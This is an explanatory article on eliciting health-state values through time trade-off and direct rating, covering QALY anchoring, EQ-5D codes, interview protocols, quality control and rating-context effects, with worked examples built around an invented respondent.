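# Eliciting human values: time trade-off, direct rating, and what to do when the answers conflict

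## What is being measured, and the main ways of asking

Value elicitation is the practice of asking people how good or bad an outcome would be, in a way that produces a number or a ranking. Health economists use it to help decide which treatments a health service should pay for, and much of the evidence on how to do it comes from them and from psychologists who study judgement. The outcome is usually a health state, which is a short description of a level of health. An elicitation method is a fixed procedure for asking, and the several methods in common use give different numbers.

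An interviewer describes a health state to Ruth, an invented respondent. In this state she can walk, wash and work as usual but has moderate pain and moderate anxiety. The interviewer asks her to place it on a line from 0 (dead) to 100 (full health), and she puts it at 55. The interviewer then asks how much of a ten-year life in that state she would give up to spend the rest in full health. She says at most a year and a half. Eight and a half years in full health are therefore worth as much to her as ten years in the state, so the state is worth 0.85 on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0, compared with 0.55 from her rating.

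Ruth's answers are plausible. *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods* (Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel, 1997) reports that 104 students gave the same health state a mean value of 55 by direct rating and 86 by time trade-off. However, the bottom of both scales in that study was the worst imaginable health, not death.

The gap matters because health services count benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs: years lived, multiplied by the value of the state in which people live them. Suppose one treatment cures people who would otherwise spend ten years in Ruth's state, and another gives ten extra years in that state to people who would otherwise die now. Leaving aside any discount for later years, the gains per patient are:

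| Treatment | QALYs gained if the state is worth 0.55 | QALYs gained if it is worth 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cure: ten years in the state become ten in full health | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Life extension: ten more years in the state | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The two treatments have fairly similar values under the rating, but under the time trade-off, the life extension is worth nearly six times as much as the cure. If the cure costs £60,000, its cost per QALY is about £13,300 using the rating and £40,000 using the time trade-off. A payer with a limit of £30,000 per QALY would therefore fund the cure under the first method and refuse it under the second.

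### What a number on the scale claims

At a minimum, the values given to health states rank them, with higher values for better states. That ranking is enough for a patient to choose between two treatments if she would live equally long with either.

A health service choosing between relief of severe pain for a few people and relief of mild pain for many must also assume that equal differences on the scale represent equal gains, so that going from 0.2 to 0.4 is as large a gain as going from 0.6 to 0.8. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. Celsius temperature is the standard example. A rise of ten degrees is the same anywhere on the scale, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Anyone who averages respondents' values also relies on this property.

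Comparing Ruth's two treatments also requires a fixed zero, because only one of them adds years, and multiplying years by values makes no sense until the zero is fixed. If we halve every state's distance from full health, her 0.55 becomes 0.775, dead moves from 0 to 0.5, and every comparison between two improvements over the same period comes out as before. But ten years in her state now count for 7.75 instead of 5.5, while six years in full health still count for 6. The longer life now ranks above the healthier one, even though nobody has changed their mind about any state.

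Health states are usually valued on a scale where dead is zero. Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, in *The Zero-Condition*, write the standard QALY model as U(Q, T) = V(Q) · T, where the value of a life is the value of its health state Q times its duration T. If the duration is zero, the value is zero in any health state. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2018), in *Setting Dead at Zero*, defend the choice of dead as zero on this ground. According to a summary of the argument by Radboudumc (2018), a Dutch university hospital, the model needs a state whose duration doesn't matter, and dead is the only candidate.

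Sampson, Parkin and Devlin disagree in *Drop Dead* (2020) and again in *Is anchoring at ‘dead’ a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?* (2024). They accept that dead people accrue no QALYs, but deny that dead is a health state to be compared with others. They observe that, in the terms of a health questionnaire, it would be a state of being unable to do anything while having no pain or anxiety, and the published values for that state are often above zero. The worst state in the questionnaire, or unconsciousness, could serve as the zero instead. They also argue that a gain in QALYs needs only an interval scale.

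That last point holds for gains over a fixed period. The comparison that flipped above is harder for them, because health services do compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it, and an extra year in whichever state sits at zero counts for nothing. Putting the worst state in a questionnaire at zero is therefore a decision about the worth of keeping people alive in it. Their case looks stronger on the practical question of whether interviewers should have to make respondents think about being dead. Some respondents judge some states to be worse than dead, and the usual scale gives those states negative values. The scale therefore has a ceiling at 1 but no natural floor, which causes a good deal of trouble. The question of anchoring at dead hardly arises for uses other than QALYs. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, which describes a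 newer way of valuing health states, treats this anchoring as an additional step that only the QALY framework requires.

### Reading an EQ-5D code

Most of the states in this literature come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A five-digit code gives the level on each dimension, always in that order. The original version has three levels, where 1 means no problems, 2 some or moderate problems, and 3 extreme problems or inability. Ruth's state is 11122. This version describes 243 states, and a newer version with five levels describes 3,125. The same code can mean different things in the two versions. For example, 33333 is the worst possible state in the three-level version but a middling one in the five-level version.

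The digits are labels, so adding them up gives nothing useful. They show which of two states is better only when one is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. For example, 11112 is better than 11122, but the codes don't show whether 11112 is better than 11121, because that depends on whether moderate anxiety is worse than moderate pain. Researchers compare such states using a value set, a table or formula that gives every state a value. They estimate it from the answers of a sample of the public.

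### Four ways to ask

In direct rating, the respondent hears something like: "The top of this scale is the best health you can imagine and the bottom is the worst. Where would you put this state?" The scale is usually a visual analogue scale, a marked line or "thermometer" running from 0 to 100. Krabbe and colleagues directly asked for an interval scale by having each student place 13 states so that the gaps between them matched the differences in preference. Converting a rating to a value depends on what the bottom of the scale represents. If Ruth's scale had ended in "worst imaginable health" and she had put dead at 10, her 55 would be halfway between dead and full health, giving a value of 0.5. Because rating involves no choice or sacrifice, economists prefer methods that infer the value from a choice, as Bleichrodt (2002) notes in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off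 utilities and standard gamble utilities*.

Time trade-off, or TTO, is one of those, and it produced Ruth's second answer. Some studies ask directly how many years people would give up. *Comparing EQ-5D-5L, PROPr, SF-6D and TTO utilities in patients with chronic skin diseases* told respondents to imagine living exactly ten more years in their current health and asked for the most time they would give up to live in full health instead. Answers started at "none" and rose in half-year steps. Other studies ask people to choose between two lives. In the British interviews behind *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a severe skin disorder, respondents chose between ten years in the described state followed by death and a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varied the length of the shorter life until they could not choose. The value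 is the number of healthy years divided by ten, provided each year counts as much as the next.

The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The interviewer asks, "You can stay in this state for the rest of your life, or take a treatment that will either restore you to full health or kill you at once. What chance of success would it need to have?" The interviewer varies the chance p until the respondent is indifferent, and p is the value of the state. For example, a respondent who would accept at most a 15% risk of death to escape the state values it at 0.85. To see why, let v be the value of the state, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, and let G be the worth of the respondent's remaining years in full health. The certain option is worth v × G and the gamble is worth p × G + (1 − p) × 0, so at indifference v = p. Because G cancels, the method doesn't need to assume anything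 about whether later years count for less than earlier ones. It does assume that people take probabilities at face value, so that a 15% risk of death has a weight of exactly 0.15.

In paired choice, respondents say only which of two states is better, so no single answer contains a number. Researchers infer the distance between the states from how a group divides. Two states lie close together if respondents split evenly between them, and far apart if they split nineteen to one. A planned series of such questions is called a discrete choice experiment. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of states. Krabbe and colleagues' 13 states formed 78 pairs, though they avoided asking about 43 because one state was better by definition. The scale from paired choices is not anchored at 0 and 1. Sampson and colleagues explain that to convert it to QALY values, researchers have to add durations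 to the descriptions, include dead among the options, or anchor the scale with a second exercise such as TTO.

### Where the methods came from

Rating comes from psychophysics, a branch of experimental psychology in which researchers asked people to judge brightness or weight and looked for the rule connecting the judgement to the stimulus. The analysis of paired choices has a related origin in the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. The standard gamble comes from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that if a person's choices among gambles obey certain axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble with a known chance of success can therefore be used to measure utility.

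TTO was designed for health care. Spencer, Rivero-Arias and colleagues (2022) show why it was needed in *The QALY at 50*, which describes a late-1960s analysis of kidney disease by the economist Herbert Klarman. He credited transplant patients with about 25% more quality-adjusted life than patients on dialysis, but had no empirical basis for the figure. George Torrance, then a doctoral student in Ontario, introduced TTO in *A generalized cost-effectiveness model for the evaluation of health programs* (1970) and used it to measure values for transplant and dialysis. Researchers usually cite the later journal article, *A Utility Maximization Model for Evaluation of Health Care Programs* by Torrance, Thomas and Sackett (1972). They developed TTO because respondents found the probabilities in the standard gamble hard to follow. Sol Fanshel and James Bush, working for New York State, independently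 published much the same idea in 1970. By the end of the century, TTO was the most common of the three numerical methods. In *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, Morimoto and Fukui (2007) counted 993 values published up to 1999 and found that 40% came from TTO, 31% from rating and 29% from the standard gamble.

### Steady answers and right answers

Suppose the interviewer returns two weeks later and Ruth gives the same two answers, 55 and a year and a half. Both methods now appear reliable, meaning they give the same answer when repeated. Validity is how well a method measures the value it is meant to measure. If both questions are meant to measure the same quantity, at least one of Ruth's answers is wrong, even though she gave both consistently.

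Checking validity directly requires a method already known to be right, and Krabbe and colleagues point out that the field has not agreed on one. Like most studies, theirs instead used convergent validity, the degree to which different methods agree. Agreement is limited evidence of validity because two methods can share an error, and disagreement alone does not show which method is wrong.

The requirement behind all such comparisons is procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same order of preference. Ruth's answers so far don't violate it, because her ratings could be lower than her TTO values for every state and still rank the states identically. In that case, one set of numbers could be converted into the other without changing the order. She would violate it if she rated state A above state B but gave up more years to escape A than to escape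 B. This is called a preference reversal, and no order-preserving conversion can remove it. Even when the order agrees, a difference in the values changes the QALYs, as the table showed.

### Three different conflicts

Two values for the same state may conflict because two people value it differently. Ruth might consistently say 0.85 and her neighbour 0.55. Such differences can be systematic. In Morimoto and Fukui's review, patients who had the disease in question gave higher values than healthy volunteers did. Better questions will not resolve this kind of conflict, because there may be no mistake to correct. We must still decide whose values should count and how to combine them. The common scale helps less with this than it seems to, because giving dead the value 0 for each of two people does not show that being dead is equally bad for both, as *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* points out.

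Or the conflict may be between what a person wants and what is good for her. Ruth may dread a state she would live with quite contentedly. Economists separate decision utility, the value a person's choices imply, from experienced utility, which concerns how her life goes once she is in the state. *Happy with Your Capabilities?*, for example, values states of well-being using people's reports of how their lives are going, whereas earlier work valued the same states using people's choices. Even a perfect interview about Ruth's preferences would not resolve this conflict.

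Ruth's conflict is a third kind, between one person's own answers. She was asked about one state on one afternoon, and her two replies cannot both be her value for it. This kind of conflict is the main subject here, and it differs from the others because we can ask the person who gave both answers about them.

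## How to run a time trade-off interview

Researchers in about two dozen countries and territories have run time trade-off interviews using the same protocol. The EuroQol Group, the research organisation behind the EQ-5D, introduced it in 2012 with its own interviewing software. *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work* (Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes how the protocol works, what went wrong in the first studies and the changes that followed.

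### One interview from start to finish

The respondent first describes her own health on the EQ-5D and answers some background questions. The interviewer then teaches the task with a practice example, living in a wheelchair. This example has to cover states both better and worse than dead. Interviewers found this easy to forget, so once the respondent has valued life in a wheelchair, the current software prompts them to have her imagine a much better or a much worse state, whichever takes her to the half of the scale she has not yet seen. She then values three practice states, followed by ten real ones.

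For each health state, the screen shows one coloured bar for Life A, in full health, and another for Life B, ten years with the listed health problems. In the script printed in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013), the interviewer asks the respondent to imagine what the choice would be like for someone like her, and asks which life she would choose.

The interviewer first offers ten years in Life A. Both lives are then equally long and Life A is healthier, so a respondent who picks Life B has probably misunderstood. The interviewer next offers no years in Life A, so the respondent chooses between dying now and living ten years in the state. Her choice shows whether she considers the state better or worse than being dead. If she considers it better, the interviewer offers five years in Life A, then changes the offer by a year at a time until she cannot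 choose. Versteegh, Attema and colleagues set out this routine in *Time to tweak the TTO* (2012), adapting it from the Measurement and Valuation of Health (MVH) study, the source of the UK's value set for the three-level EQ-5D.

Suppose the next state on Ruth's screen combines moderate problems with walking and moderate pain.

| Question | Life A: full health | Life B: in the state | Ruth prefers |
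| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | Life A |
| 2 | 0 years (immediate death) | 10 years | Life B |
| 3 | 5 years | 10 years | Life B |
| 4 | 6 years | 10 years | Life B |
| 5 | 7 years | 10 years | Neither |

Seven years in full health are worth as much to her as ten in the state, so the state's value is 7/10 = 0.70. If she had chosen Life A at seven years, the offer would have gone back to six and a half. The smallest step is half a year, so recorded values move in steps of 0.05. When she settles on an answer, she confirms it in a pop-up. The software stores every choice she made and the time between her clicks.

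Dividing by ten assumes constant proportional trade-off, which means Ruth would give up the same share of a life however long it was. She gave up three years out of ten, so she should give up six out of twenty. The result can also shift if she discounts later years, dislikes losses, or gives extra weight to the unit in which she states her answer.

### The older task for states worse than dead

Suppose the interviewer asks Ruth the second question about a much worse state, and she chooses to die now. No period in full health is short enough to match ten years in that state, so the basic task cannot give it a value. Her answer also applies only to ten years. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) point out in *Time trade-off* that some people would accept a state for a while but not for the whole period.

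Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming that it does not arise. Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, reviewed 369 studies and found that 90% treated every state as better than dead. Most of the others copied the MVH study, which offered a choice between immediate death and a life of t years, made up of t − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. The interviewer varies x until the respondent cannot choose. At that point the bad years and the good years cancel out. If v is the value of the state, then (t − x) · v + x = 0, which gives

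v = −x/(t − x).

With t = 10, a respondent who needs five healthy years to make up for five years in the state gives it a value of −1. One who needs nine and a half healthy years to make up for six months in the state gives it a value of −9.5/0.5 = −19.

The order of the two periods is a compromise. Torrance's earlier version put the healthy years first, but respondents could then imagine enjoying those years and ending their lives before the bad ones began. The MVH order prevents this by putting the bad years first, but it requires respondents to believe in a full recovery from a dreadful state, which can seem unrealistic when the description resembles a terminal illness.

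The arithmetic causes more trouble than the wording. In the basic task, each year traded changes the value by 0.1. In this task, raising the healthy years from five to six moves the value from −1 to −1.5, and raising them from eight to nine moves it from −4 to −9. The lowest possible value depends only on the smallest unit of time the researcher chose. It is −9 with whole years, −19 with half-years, −39 with quarters and −119 with months.

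One of these values can dominate an average. Suppose nine of ten respondents value a state at 0.5, halfway between dead and full health, and the tenth gives the lowest answer available. With half-year units the mean is (4.5 − 19)/10 = −1.45, far below the value of 0 assigned to dead. Changing only the unit, to three months, lowers the mean to −3.45.

Researchers usually respond by rescaling negative values so that none falls below −1. The common formula replaces a negative value v with v/(1 − v), which equals −x/t. The tenth respondent's −19 becomes −0.95, and the mean rises to 0.355. This gives a more sensible average but changes what people said. A respondent who treated five years in the state as cancelling five healthy years meant −1, but the formula records −0.5, which implies that it takes ten bad years to cancel five good ones. Tilling and colleagues see no obvious reason why −1 should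 be the limit, since a year of extreme pain might well be as bad as two years of full health are good. They also cite an objection by Donald Patrick and co-authors that the rescaled values are no longer on the same scale as the positive ones. If so, every value set built this way is wrong to average the two together.

### Adding healthy years in front

Angela Robinson and Anne Spencer proposed a different solution in 2006. Lead-time TTO puts the same number of healthy years, say ten, at the start of both lives. Life B becomes ten years in full health followed by ten in the state, and Life A is x years in full health. A respondent who hates the state can now give up some of the added years to avoid it. When she cannot choose,

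x = 10 + 10v, so v = (x − 10)/10.

If Ruth regards four healthy years as equal to the twenty-year Life B, the value of the state is (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. She would give up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. If her answer were thirteen years, the same formula would give 0.3. The same task can produce both positive and negative values, and each year in her answer changes the value by 0.1. The formula also assumes additive independence, which means that the value of the years in the state does not depend on the healthy years before them.

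The lowest possible value is now minus the lead time divided by the time in the state. Ten years of each gives −1, while ten years of lead and five in the state gives −2. A longer lead should let people express stronger dislikes, but it also changes their answers. Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues interviewed 200 members of the public for *A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO* (2010) and found that values depended on the ratio of lead time to time in the state. According to Attema and colleagues, longer leads lower the values even of states that people consider better than dead. In Devlin's study, under 5% of respondents held views too extreme for any variant to capture. The meaning of negative values is also less certain, because only 70% of the respondents who gave the worst state a negative value said in a separate question that it was worse than dead.

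Lag time, which places the extra healthy years after the state, should give the same answers if people do not discount the future. Devlin and colleagues found that with lag time people gave up less time for severe states, which implies higher values, but Versteegh and colleagues found lower values with lag time in an online study of 6,222 Dutch adults.

### The composite method and its first test

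Lead-time TTO performed poorly in that online study and in a four-country study run in group or online settings. Many respondents gave up all the available time even for states that were clearly not severe, and many answers were exactly 0. The EuroQol Group therefore kept the basic task for states better than dead and added lead time only when a respondent would give up all ten healthy years. This combination, called composite TTO, gives values from 1 down to −1. A respondent who would have given up more than the ten added years runs out of time to trade and is recorded at −1. Analysts can allow for this by using regression models that treat −1 as "−1 or lower".

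Janssen and colleagues tested the method in face-to-face interviews with 121 people in Rotterdam, each of whom valued ten health states from the five-level EQ-5D.

| State | Mean value | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21111 | 0.946 | 0.142 |
| 11221 | 0.940 | 0.120 |
| 12112 | 0.913 | 0.152 |
| 33133 | 0.814 | 0.182 |
| 52221 | 0.703 | 0.357 |
| 44113 | 0.633 | 0.389 |
| 52324 | 0.420 | 0.529 |
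| 55523 | 0.245 | 0.589 |
| 11145 | 0.176 | 0.627 |
| 53555 | −0.104 | 0.612 |

The means fall and the spread widens sharply as the states get worse. Respondents agreed that mild problems are mild, but their answers for some severe states clustered at both 0 and −1. Almost everyone found the instructions clear (98%) and the task easy to understand (95%), though 60% found it difficult to decide exactly where the two lives became equal. The median answer took seven questions and 68 seconds, compared with five questions and 37 seconds in the four-country study, and four questions and 17 seconds online.

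This is good evidence that people can do the task with a skilled interviewer beside them, but weaker evidence about the method itself. The four interviewers were the paper's own authors, and the earlier studies differed in both task and setting, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the composite design. The validity test was also easy to pass, since it required only that mild states score high and severe ones low.

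The composite method also lacks the main advantage of lead time, which is using a single task for the whole scale. Respondents again face a direct choice between death and ten years in the state. Tilling and colleagues suspected that this choice makes people exaggerate their dislike of the state. In the older British data, neighbouring states on either side of 0 were at least twice as far apart as neighbouring states elsewhere on the scale. It remained unclear whether that gap reflected real preferences or the switch between tasks. The composite method has nonetheless become the standard, and *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* specifies it for the 1,200 interviews behind a new UK value set.

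### Design choices and their effects

Attema and colleagues list 25 features of a TTO study that may alter the values. The most basic is duration, which most studies set at ten or twenty years and some set at the respondent's life expectancy. Under constant proportional trade-off, the choice should not affect the values. They tend to fall as the period lengthens, but the findings are mixed and some studies show the opposite. No single period suits a whole population, because one that is realistic for a 25-year-old is unrealistic for an 80-year-old.

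The smallest unit of time a respondent can trade matters most for mild states. With half-year steps, someone who would give up two months has to answer either nothing or six months, which gives the state a value of 1 or 0.95. To avoid this, the MVH routine asked anyone who refused nine and a half healthy years whether she would give up any time at all, and recorded the answer in weeks. Researchers must also decide which life to vary, and almost all vary the healthy one. Fixing the healthy years and asking how many years in the health state would be equally good generally gives much lower values.

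The interviewer can ask directly for a number of years (an open question) or use a search like Ruth's. Hao, Heintz and colleagues (2019) compared the two in *Influence of elicitation procedure and phrasing on health state valuations*, where patients with type 2 diabetes in Nanjing valued their own health. They asked every other patient the open question and used the search with the rest, 80 in each group. The mean value was 0.87 with the open question and 0.70 with the search.

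Interviewers noticed that some patients disliked being asked to "give up" time, so the researchers tried an open question that avoided the phrase and compared Life A with Life B. The mean fell to 0.74, which no longer differed significantly from the search result. This suggests that much of the gap came from the wording, but the finding is tentative because only 33 patients answered this version and the researchers recruited them after the rest. Ternent and Tsuchiya (2012) reach similar advice by different reasoning in *A note on the expected biases in conventional iterative health state valuation*. They recommend asking which life the respondent prefers, not whether she would give up years. Ruth's original 0.85 came from an open question about giving up time, so the wording may explain part of the difference between that score and her rating of 0.55.

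Respondents find diagrams easier than numbers, so most interviewers use a board or a screen. Its design can also influence answers, because it shows the range of values respondents can choose from. Readers of published studies often cannot check for this effect. In the review by Tilling and colleagues, 47% of studies left it unclear whether respondents had seen any visual aid, and two-thirds did not report the wording of the question.

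Personal interviews cost the most and give the best data. The instructions were clear to 60% of respondents in the online study, compared with 89% in the four-country study and 98% in the Rotterdam interviews. Respondents working alone online put in less effort as they went on, answering about 0.4 fewer questions for each successive state. An interviewer can answer respondents' questions and notice when they lose interest, but may influence their answers, because people find it easier to agree than to disagree and react even to small words of encouragement.

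### How the search can move the answer

Each respondent reaches a value through a fixed sequence of offers, and that sequence can affect the value she settles on. One reason is anchoring, in which people who are unsure of their preferences take the first figure they see as a hint. C. H. Samuelsen and co-authors varied the starting offer in a lead-time task and found that higher starts led to higher values. The order of later offers can also matter. Attema and colleagues cite a study in which values were 0.10 to 0.15 higher when the offers moved down from the top one step at a time than when they alternated between high and low.

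Another reason is that some values take more questions to reach than others. In Ruth's routine, a respondent who declares the two lives equal at the first question gives a value of 1, at the second 0, and at the third 0.5. A value of 0.7 takes five questions and 0.9 takes seven. Respondents who want to finish quickly will therefore tend to give 1, 0 or 0.5, and mild states will get values that are too low because their correct values take more questions to reach. Bisection, which halves the remaining range with each question, doesn't reward early stopping because it takes the same number of questions whatever the answers.

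Ternent and Tsuchiya predict further effects from research on willingness to pay, where economists have studied repeated offers more closely. Starting at 0.5 should pull higher values down and lower values up. Respondents may also treat the offers as bargaining and refuse an acceptable number of healthy years in the hope of more, which would raise the values. A board that ends at 0 may discourage them from giving values below 0. All three effects push values upwards between 0 and 0.5, so Ternent and Tsuchiya expect the most distortion in that range. They call for experiments to test these predictions. If the pull towards the middle is real, TTO understates the difference between mild and severe states, and therefore the benefit of moving patients from a severe state to a mild one.

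Varying the starting offer between respondents would reveal the effect but not remove it, because no starting point is correct. The EuroQol Group tried a different search routine in 2013 and found too little improvement to adopt it.

### Warning signs and quality control

Refusal to trade any time is the most common oddity in TTO data. In a review, Trude Arnesen and Mari Trommald found that the average share of non-traders was 57%. Some may not have engaged with the task, some may have been unable to trade a small enough amount of time, and some may sincerely regard life as too valuable to shorten for better health. Attema and colleagues therefore consider excluding them inappropriate. They also note that people with less education are more likely to refuse, so exclusion would skew the sample.

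Clusters at 0, 0.5 and 1 suggest shortcuts, but a cluster at 0 can have another cause. EuroQol researchers examined records from the first national studies and found that some interviewers had regularly left out the explanation of the worse-than-dead task and had obtained no negative values. Their respondents may have stopped at 0 because they did not know they could go lower.

Respondents may also value a worse state above a better one. In those first studies, roughly 20% gave at least one state a lower value than 55555, the worst state in the questionnaire. Confusion, random error and learning during the interview can all cause this. Dropping everyone who misorders a pair of states could remove up to half the sample, and some of those people may just be unsure. *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states* reports that the interviewer and the conduct of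 the interview were each associated with illogical answers, so the respondent is not always at fault.

EuroQol's quality control is therefore directed mainly at interviewers. While the study is still running, its software flags an interview if any of these conditions holds:

- The interviewer did not explain the worse-than-dead task during the wheelchair example.
- The wheelchair example took less than three minutes.
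- The respondent valued the worst state at least 0.5 above the state she valued lowest.
- The ten real states took less than five minutes in total.

An interviewer with four or more flags in the first ten interviews has to retrain. After ten more interviews, the study team decides whether to keep the interviewer or dismiss them and delete their data. The threshold is lenient because flagged interviews may contain sincere answers and new interviewers need practice. EuroQol recommends about 100 interviews for each interviewer so that they have time to improve from feedback. Later studies have adapted the rules. For example, *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the ‘Lite’ Protocol* doubled the minimum time to ten minutes because each person valued twenty states.

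Stolk and colleagues, most of whom worked for EuroQol's research foundation, report that clustering, inconsistencies and differences between interviewers fell dramatically in studies that followed the new rules. Some of that fall may have come from deleting poor data rather than from better interviewing. The flags cannot detect an error that careful respondents share, such as a pull towards the starting offer, but they do catch interviewers who fail to follow the protocol. In *The EQ-5D-3L valuation study for Bermuda*, which used an online version of the protocol, two interviewers kept breaking the rules after retraining, so the investigators removed them and discarded their data.

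*Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* (Paveliu, Olariu and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of what such checks remove. The study started with 1,674 respondents and first dropped 25 whose interviewers had been excluded for breaking the protocol. It then dropped 81 whose interviewer had too many flags, had completed fewer than 20 interviews or had not shown the worse-than-dead example. Finally, it dropped 12 who had traded no time, given every state the same value or answered illogically. That left 1,556 people. The last two steps changed the average value across all states only from 0.51 to 0.50.

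## How to run a direct rating task

A rating task can fit on two sheets of paper. *Assessment of the Visual Analogue Scale (VAS) as a Valuation Method* (Wittrup-Jensen, Lauridsen and Pedersen, 2008) describes a Danish postal survey in which each page showed a vertical scale with boxes containing health states, four on each side. Respondents drew a line from each box to the matching point on the scale, rating 16 states without an interviewer. The method also works in large interview surveys. *Health state valuations from the general public using the visual analogue scale* (Gudex, Dolan and colleagues) reports its use in 3,395 interviews with a representative sample of British adults.

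### Setting up the scale and the cards

The standard EuroQol scale is a 20 cm line drawn like a thermometer, with "best imaginable health state" at 100 and "worst imaginable health state" at 0. The bottom label needs the most thought. If it is "dead", the ratings need little conversion, but respondents cannot rate a state as worse than dead. Using "worst imaginable health" lets them do so, but they must also rate dead. The exact wording may matter less than this choice. *Testing the interval-level measurement property of multi-item visual analogue scales* (2006), one of the few direct checks, compared 212 people who used the standard scale with 97 whose scale had a different bottom label, and found no sign of bias.

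Respondents also need to know how long each state lasts. In the standard postal version, each state lasts one year and what happens afterwards is unknown. Ratings tend to fall as the period lengthens, so researchers who want to compare ratings with ten-year TTO values should describe states that last ten years.

An interviewer can then take the respondent through the cards in stages. *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* (Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues, 2011) describes a procedure used with Dutch patients. Each patient first ranked 20 cards, including one for dead and one for full health, from best to worst. They then placed the best card on the scale, then the worst, then the one that seemed closest to halfway between them. Next they placed two more cards in the gaps on either side of the middle one, and then the rest. The interviewer told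 patients to make the distances between cards match the differences they perceived between the states.

Unlike ranking, rating requires respondents to space the outcomes so that equal gaps represent equal improvements, and they can easily forget this. In an interview, but not in a postal questionnaire, the interviewer can point to two equal gaps and ask whether the two improvements really seem equally large.

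Ranking the states before rating them probably changes the ratings. Ruth's original state, 11122, had a mean rating of 55.5 in the Danish postal survey, which had no ranking step, and 71.1 in Danish interviews that began with one. The worst state, 33333, had a lower mean rating in the interviews, 4.1 compared with 12.0 by post. Wittrup-Jensen and colleagues suggest that after ranking the states, people relate each one to its neighbours and use more of the scale. The surveys also differed in their respondents, the states they included and whether an interviewer was present, so ranking may explain only part of the difference.

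### Turning ratings into values

Suppose Ruth rates a new state at 60, dead at 20 and full health at 95. Her rating becomes a value when we measure how far the state lies along the distance from dead to full health:

value = (state − dead) / (full health − dead) = (60 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 0.53.

Her full health is below 100 because "no problems on five dimensions" can fall short of the best health she can imagine.

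If she rates dead above a state, the same formula gives a negative value. A state at 10 becomes (10 − 20)/75 = −0.13. Her lowest possible value, for a state at the bottom of the scale, is −20/75 = −0.27. For someone who rates dead at 60 and full health at 95, the lowest is −60/35 = −1.71. The lowest possible value therefore depends on where each person puts dead, and people disagree widely about that. In the Danish postal survey, the average rating of dead was about 15, slightly above the worst state in the questionnaire, but individual ratings ranged from 0 to 93.

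A high rating for dead can also produce extreme values. If a respondent rates dead at 80, full health at 95 and the state at 20, the state's value is (20 − 80)/(95 − 80) = −4. Wittrup-Jensen and colleagues cut off such values at −1. This limits their effect on the average but changes the respondent's answer, as also happens in the older TTO task for states worse than dead.

The formula gives misleading values when a respondent rates dead above full health. If she rates dead at 95, full health at 60 and a state at 70, the formula gives 0.71 for a state she considers better than full health and worse than dead. Researchers normally exclude these respondents, who made up only 0.9% of the Danish sample. Missing answers were a much more common problem, because 21% had left dead, full health or both unrated. Together, the exclusions removed 30% of the sample and reduced the share of people over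 65 from 20% to 14%. An interviewer, or a web page that requires both ratings, could prevent most of that loss.

The result also depends on whether ratings are rescaled before or after averaging. Ruth's value is 0.53. Suppose a second respondent also puts the state at 60, but dead at 50 and full health at 100, which gives 0.20. The average of their values is 0.37. Averaging their raw ratings first and then rescaling gives 0.40, because this method gives more weight to the person who left more space between dead and full health. Ruth shouldn't have more influence just because she used more of the line, so it is better to rescale each person's ratings first, as Krabbe and colleagues did, and to report how many extreme values result.

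### Why a rating depends on the other states

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people who rate a set of things compromise between two habits. They place each item according to where it lies between the extremes, and they also try to use every part of the scale about equally often. His range-frequency model expresses the compromise as

J = wR + (1 − w)F.

J is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the state's position in the range shown, so a state halfway between the worst and the best has R = 0.5. F is its rank, scaled from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. The weight w sets how much R counts relative to F.

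Suppose a state has R = 0.5 and w is 0.5. If most of the other states are worse, F might be 0.8, which gives a rating of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If most of the others are better, F might be 0.2 and the rating would be 0.35, even though the respondent's view of the state has not changed. The model applies to any batch of ratings, including the scores people give to AI systems' answers.

Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations*, tested this with 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam. Each student ranked six states, then rated them on a scale from immediate death to full health. All the students rated states A to D, while 87 also rated E and F and the other 85 also rated G and H. State B, which involved frequent light to moderate pain and some limits on work and leisure, ranked above two other states in the set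 with E and F, and above three in the set with G and H. A, C and D had the same rank in both sets.

| State | Mean rating alongside E and F | Mean rating alongside G and H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0.924 | 0.927 |
| A | 0.831 | 0.834 |
| B | 0.615 | 0.715 |
| D | 0.400 | 0.411 |

Only B's rating changed, by 0.10 in both cities. If dead and full health count as part of the set, B's rank position rose from 3/7 to 4/7, so the model with w = 0.5 predicts a rise of 0.07. The groups gave similar answers about B in a standard gamble, so it is unlikely that one group simply disliked the state more.

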